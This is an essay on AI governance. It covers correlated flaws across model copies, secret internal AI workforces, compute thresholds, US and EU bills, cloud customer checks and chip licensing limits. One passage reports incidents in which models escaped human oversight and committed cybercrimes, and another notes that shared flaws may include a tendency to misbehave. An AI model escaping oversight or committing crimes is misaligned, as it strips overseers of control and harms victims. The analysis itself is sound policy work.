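Copies of a model have the same parameters, so an input that misleads one will often mislead the others. Human employees differ more. If an unusual instruction would lead 1% of people to do something harmful, about 100,000 of ten million employees would do it, and the rest might notice. If instead there is a 1% chance that an AI model has this weakness, there is a 1% chance that all ten million of its copies do the harmful thing, and otherwise none do.

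If each model has a 1% chance of failing, dividing the work equally among four models with unrelated flaws creates about a 4% chance that at least one fails, but only a one in 100 million chance that all four do. Rival models may share flaws, though, because developers train them on similar text and sometimes on each other's answers. If half of the 1% risk had a common source, all four would fail together about 0.5% of the time, half as often as a single model would. Having four models also helps little if one company runs 90% of the AI workers.

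A shared flaw could be a tendency to misbehave as well as to make mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the US Senate in September, after a summer of incidents involving multiple agents, pointing to models that had escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes.

### Work that outsiders can't see

A developer that kept its best model and most of its chips for its own research could build a large lead before anyone reacted. Ord thinks companies could make their best models much more intelligent without outsiders knowing. Governments then couldn't tell whether progress was speeding up or whether they needed emergency measures, and the eventual release would be a bigger shock.

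Two companies might sell equally good models while one runs 100,000 AI workers internally and the other runs a million. Competition between equally good models may even push companies to move chips from serving customers to research. But a company that sells less loses revenue to its rivals, and rivals with equally good models may soon make the same discoveries.

### Acting without many people's cooperation

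Governments and companies depend on soldiers, officials and engineers who can refuse an order, quit or tell a journalist. AI workers could remove much of this potential resistance if they were capable enough and did what they were told. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 officials and would fail if a tenth of them refused. If AI workers replaced 950 of them, the plan could go ahead even if the other 50 all refused.

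*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a similar concern about democracy. Industrialization may have encouraged democracy by making workers more valuable and bringing them together in cities, where they could organize and strike. If robots did all the work, a strike would achieve nothing.

Trammell and Ho suggest this view may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labor has little economic value, especially the elderly. This is evidence that people could keep an income without valuable labor, but it is weaker evidence that they could keep power. A government that wanted to abandon its pensioners today would need officials and police to carry out the decision, and AI could replace those workers too.

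Having several equally good models available might even make it easier for a government to act without people's cooperation. A government that one developer turned away could go to another, or run an open-weight model on its own chips. Its opponents could use equally good models, but would probably have far fewer chips.

### Rivals, landlords, courts and users

Others could still resist a company with a huge fleet. Rivals could offer its customers an alternative and use their own AI workers to defend against it. Landlords could end its leases, courts could order it to stop, and users could leave and stop paying.

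These checks are strongest against companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which need chips from other companies and payments from customers. Google depends less on either. Companies that rent out computing power, such as SpaceX, may also act slowly, because they have to give notice and would lose the rent. Courts and users can respond only to what they know about, which leaves secret internal use largely unchecked.

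Governments can move faster, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. But a government could also use that power against political opponents, and the developers and data center operators in its territory would find it hard to refuse.

### What training-compute thresholds miss

Many regulators use training compute to decide which AI models deserve attention. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that training compute suits this purpose because it roughly tracks performance, developers can estimate it in advance, and others can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares smaller developers. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ with a revenue test.

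A threshold based on training compute does not measure how many copies of a model a company runs. If two companies download the same model, and one runs 1,000 copies and the other ten million, the training compute is identical.

Using more compute for inference can also make a model perform like one trained with more compute. In an example from Ord, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. A task that normally took 60,000 tokens would then take 600 million, and at $1 per million tokens, its cost would rise from 6 cents to $600. Someone seeking one dangerous piece of information, such as how to make a biological weapon, might gladly pay that, but someone who wanted to run millions of AI workers could not pay it for every task.

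Ruiloba Portilla argues that thresholds are still useful. The analysis came out of a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the 25-fold rate given earlier, a model trained with a thousandth of the compute would need about 16,000 times as much inference compute to catch up, which is close to Ord's figure. But scores level off as token budgets grow, so the model may never catch up. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget. Regulators can therefore still use training compute to find the most capable models, as long as they allow for some improvement from inference.

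This evidence comes from single runs on a few benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics, and it leaves out repeated attempts with a checker. It is also only about how good a model is, so it doesn't answer the objection about the number of copies.

Ruiloba Portilla is more concerned about developers who use inference to create training data for better models. The cost of reaching a given score on the Intelligence Index has been falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce. Ord notes that the EU's rules count this computation toward the training threshold. But oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the EU market, so a model kept for internal use can escape oversight.

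Ord suggests adding a lower threshold for models that developers have trained to use a lot of inference, or judging models by what they can do. Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. This would best address concentrated computing power, since a company can move its chips from one model to another.

### What current laws and bills cover

Members of the US Congress have proposed three major bills on the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by early December 2026.

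| Law or bill | Status | How it bears on inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted | Developers must account for inference compute under its code of practice; regulators can also select models by capability |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted | Selects companies by training compute and revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Independent evaluation of models, with no binding federal safety standards |
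| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before a company can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before internal use, and possible limits on what goes into developing a model |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating computing power itself. It would also let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such an order could halt millions of copies with the same flaw, but hospitals and businesses that relied on them would then need another model and a provider with enough spare chips to run it.

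Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, which representatives introduced in July, tied a developer's duties to its size. That is a step toward regulating companies instead of models, although a developer's size may not reflect how much computing power it has.

### Reporting and testing

Governments could require companies to report how much computing power they use and how much of that is used internally. In Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that developers report the computation used to train and run each large model. They would start with quarterly estimates and later provide cryptographic proof. The requirement would cover any model running at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 1,000 H100s.

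American proposals on internal use have been more modest. A House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers publish a framework explaining how they decide on internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's main duties largely mirror recent state laws. A company could comply without revealing how many agents it ran internally.

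Companies will probably object that their chip fleets are a trade secret. A count of chips is also a rough guide to the work they do. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, for example, uses separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing responses, which gets more output from them without raising their peak speed. Regulators would learn more from the number of tokens a company produces and the share it uses itself.

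Regulators also need to know what models can do with large token budgets, since a model that fails a test with one million tokens may pass it with 50 million. Ord recommends assuming a lot of inference compute when testing for dangerous abilities. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before both internal and external use. The other two bills rely on independent organizations. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners also want mandatory independent audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

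Testers can't match the largest users' spending, however. The Navier–Stokes run cost several million dollars, so testing a model on 100 problems at that scale would cost several hundred million. Testers could use smaller budgets and extrapolate, but they might miss an ability that appears only when thousands of agents work together.

### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies could verify who rents large numbers of chips and report unusual customers, much as banks do with large transfers. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers in January 2024, but hadn't finalized it when the administration changed a year later.

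Ord expects such checks to work less well as inference becomes more important, because developers can spread it over many sites. If the rule applied to anyone renting 10,000 chips, a customer could rent 1,000 from each of 100 companies and run 100,000 without triggering the rule. Regulators watching the largest data centers would miss this too.

Larger fleets of chips are harder to hide. At the end of 2025, companies other than the five hyperscalers owned about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, so a secret fleet of one million would have needed about a sixth of them. Customer checks could reveal an attempt to rent a very large AI workforce, even if they missed a criminal with a few hundred chips. Such checks would not restrain Google or Meta, which can run their models on their own chips.

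### Competition law

Carvalho calls competition policy a critical tool against concentrated AI power. Authorities could block mergers or make a company such as Google separate its cloud business from its AI developer. American authorities can already challenge mergers that harm competition, but forcing a company to split up would take a major court victory or a new law.

Governments would first have to show that the market is concentrated. At the end of 2025, concentration in the use of all running AI chips was probably well below their threshold, so they would need to argue that the chips running the leading models are a separate market.

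Splitting off Google's cloud business would stop Google from moving its chips to DeepMind whenever it liked. But the new cloud company would own the same chips, so ownership would be just as concentrated. DeepMind would have to rent computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so the split would remove the rival best able to compete without renting. A government that relied on these companies for national security might also prefer to leave them alone.

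### Public computing power and guaranteed access

In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that governments and nonprofits develop AI in the public interest. Aguirre doubts that open-weight models will be enough to spread power, noting that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. Users can also remove the safety measures from models they download.

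A public fleet would have to be very large to balance private ones. At the $50 million per megawatt given earlier, one gigawatt would cost about $50 billion and, if Patel's forecast is right, provide about half a percent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2028. That would be useful to hospitals and universities, but it wouldn't restrain a company with 20 times as much. A government with a fleet large enough to restrain such a company would also have an AI workforce large enough to act without its citizens' cooperation.

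Governments could also spread ownership of the companies. Trammell and Ho compare several schemes by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives citizens money, but their only say over the companies is their vote in elections. A public investment fund lets the state vote as a shareholder, while giving shares directly to citizens lets them cast the shareholder votes themselves.

At the extreme, citizens would own individual machines and be able to switch them off, which would restore something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho include this mainly as an illustration, and they warn of immense risks if governments did it badly. Alaska already has a public fund that pays dividends to residents, but owning shares in a fund gives ordinary people little influence over what a particular data center does.

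Under guaranteed access, owners would keep their chips but have to serve everyone on fair terms. Aguirre wants everyone to have access to trustworthy AI assistants that are legally required to put their users' interests first. Leicht's bargain over data centers would achieve something similar for countries by contract.

A right to use a model means little without a right to a certain amount of computation. Ord points out that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference compute. If every person in the world were entitled to 100,000 output tokens a day, supplying them would take about 9.5 billion tokens a second. By the earlier estimates, that daily allowance is enough for at most an hour of a software engineer's work. Depending on the length of the inputs, the total is between 0.5 and 19 times what the newest Nvidia chips could produce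 at the end of 2025. Guaranteed access could also conflict with safety, because blocking a dangerous model takes it away from everyone who uses it.

### Limits on growth

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. It could also limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models" and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

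Those inputs could plausibly include the chips a developer uses for experiments and internal agents. Chips that serve customers don't fit the wording as well, so a company might still build an enormous commercial workforce. Most of the bill's measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If the world's capacity to run AI models keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, it will be about six times as large by then.

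Slower growth in the world's computing power protects the companies that already have the most. The newcomer in the earlier example, which buys half of all new capacity, reaches 35% of the world's total in a year. If a law limited the world's growth to 20% a year, the newcomer would reach only 8%. A limit on each company's total computing power would avoid this problem, because smaller companies could keep growing.

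In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes international limits on both training and running AI. No model could be trained with more than 10²⁷ operations in total, or run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The second limit is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. It would restrict the size of a single AI system more than the total amount of AI a company could run. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to run 17 separate systems at the limit.

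Aguirre would enforce these limits partly through the chips. Each chip would do a certain amount of computation, then stop unless a "governor" renewed its license. It could also confirm its location and connect only to approved chips. These controls could work even if a company spread its AI workers over hundreds of sites. Aguirre acknowledges that people will worry about surveillance, and that as chips get faster, the limits will apply to smaller and smaller clusters.

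Whoever issued the licenses would also have a great deal of power, because they could shut down a rival country's AI workers, or a political opponent's, without owning any chips. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could revoke a license would make abuse harder, but it would also make it more difficult to stop a dangerous model quickly.
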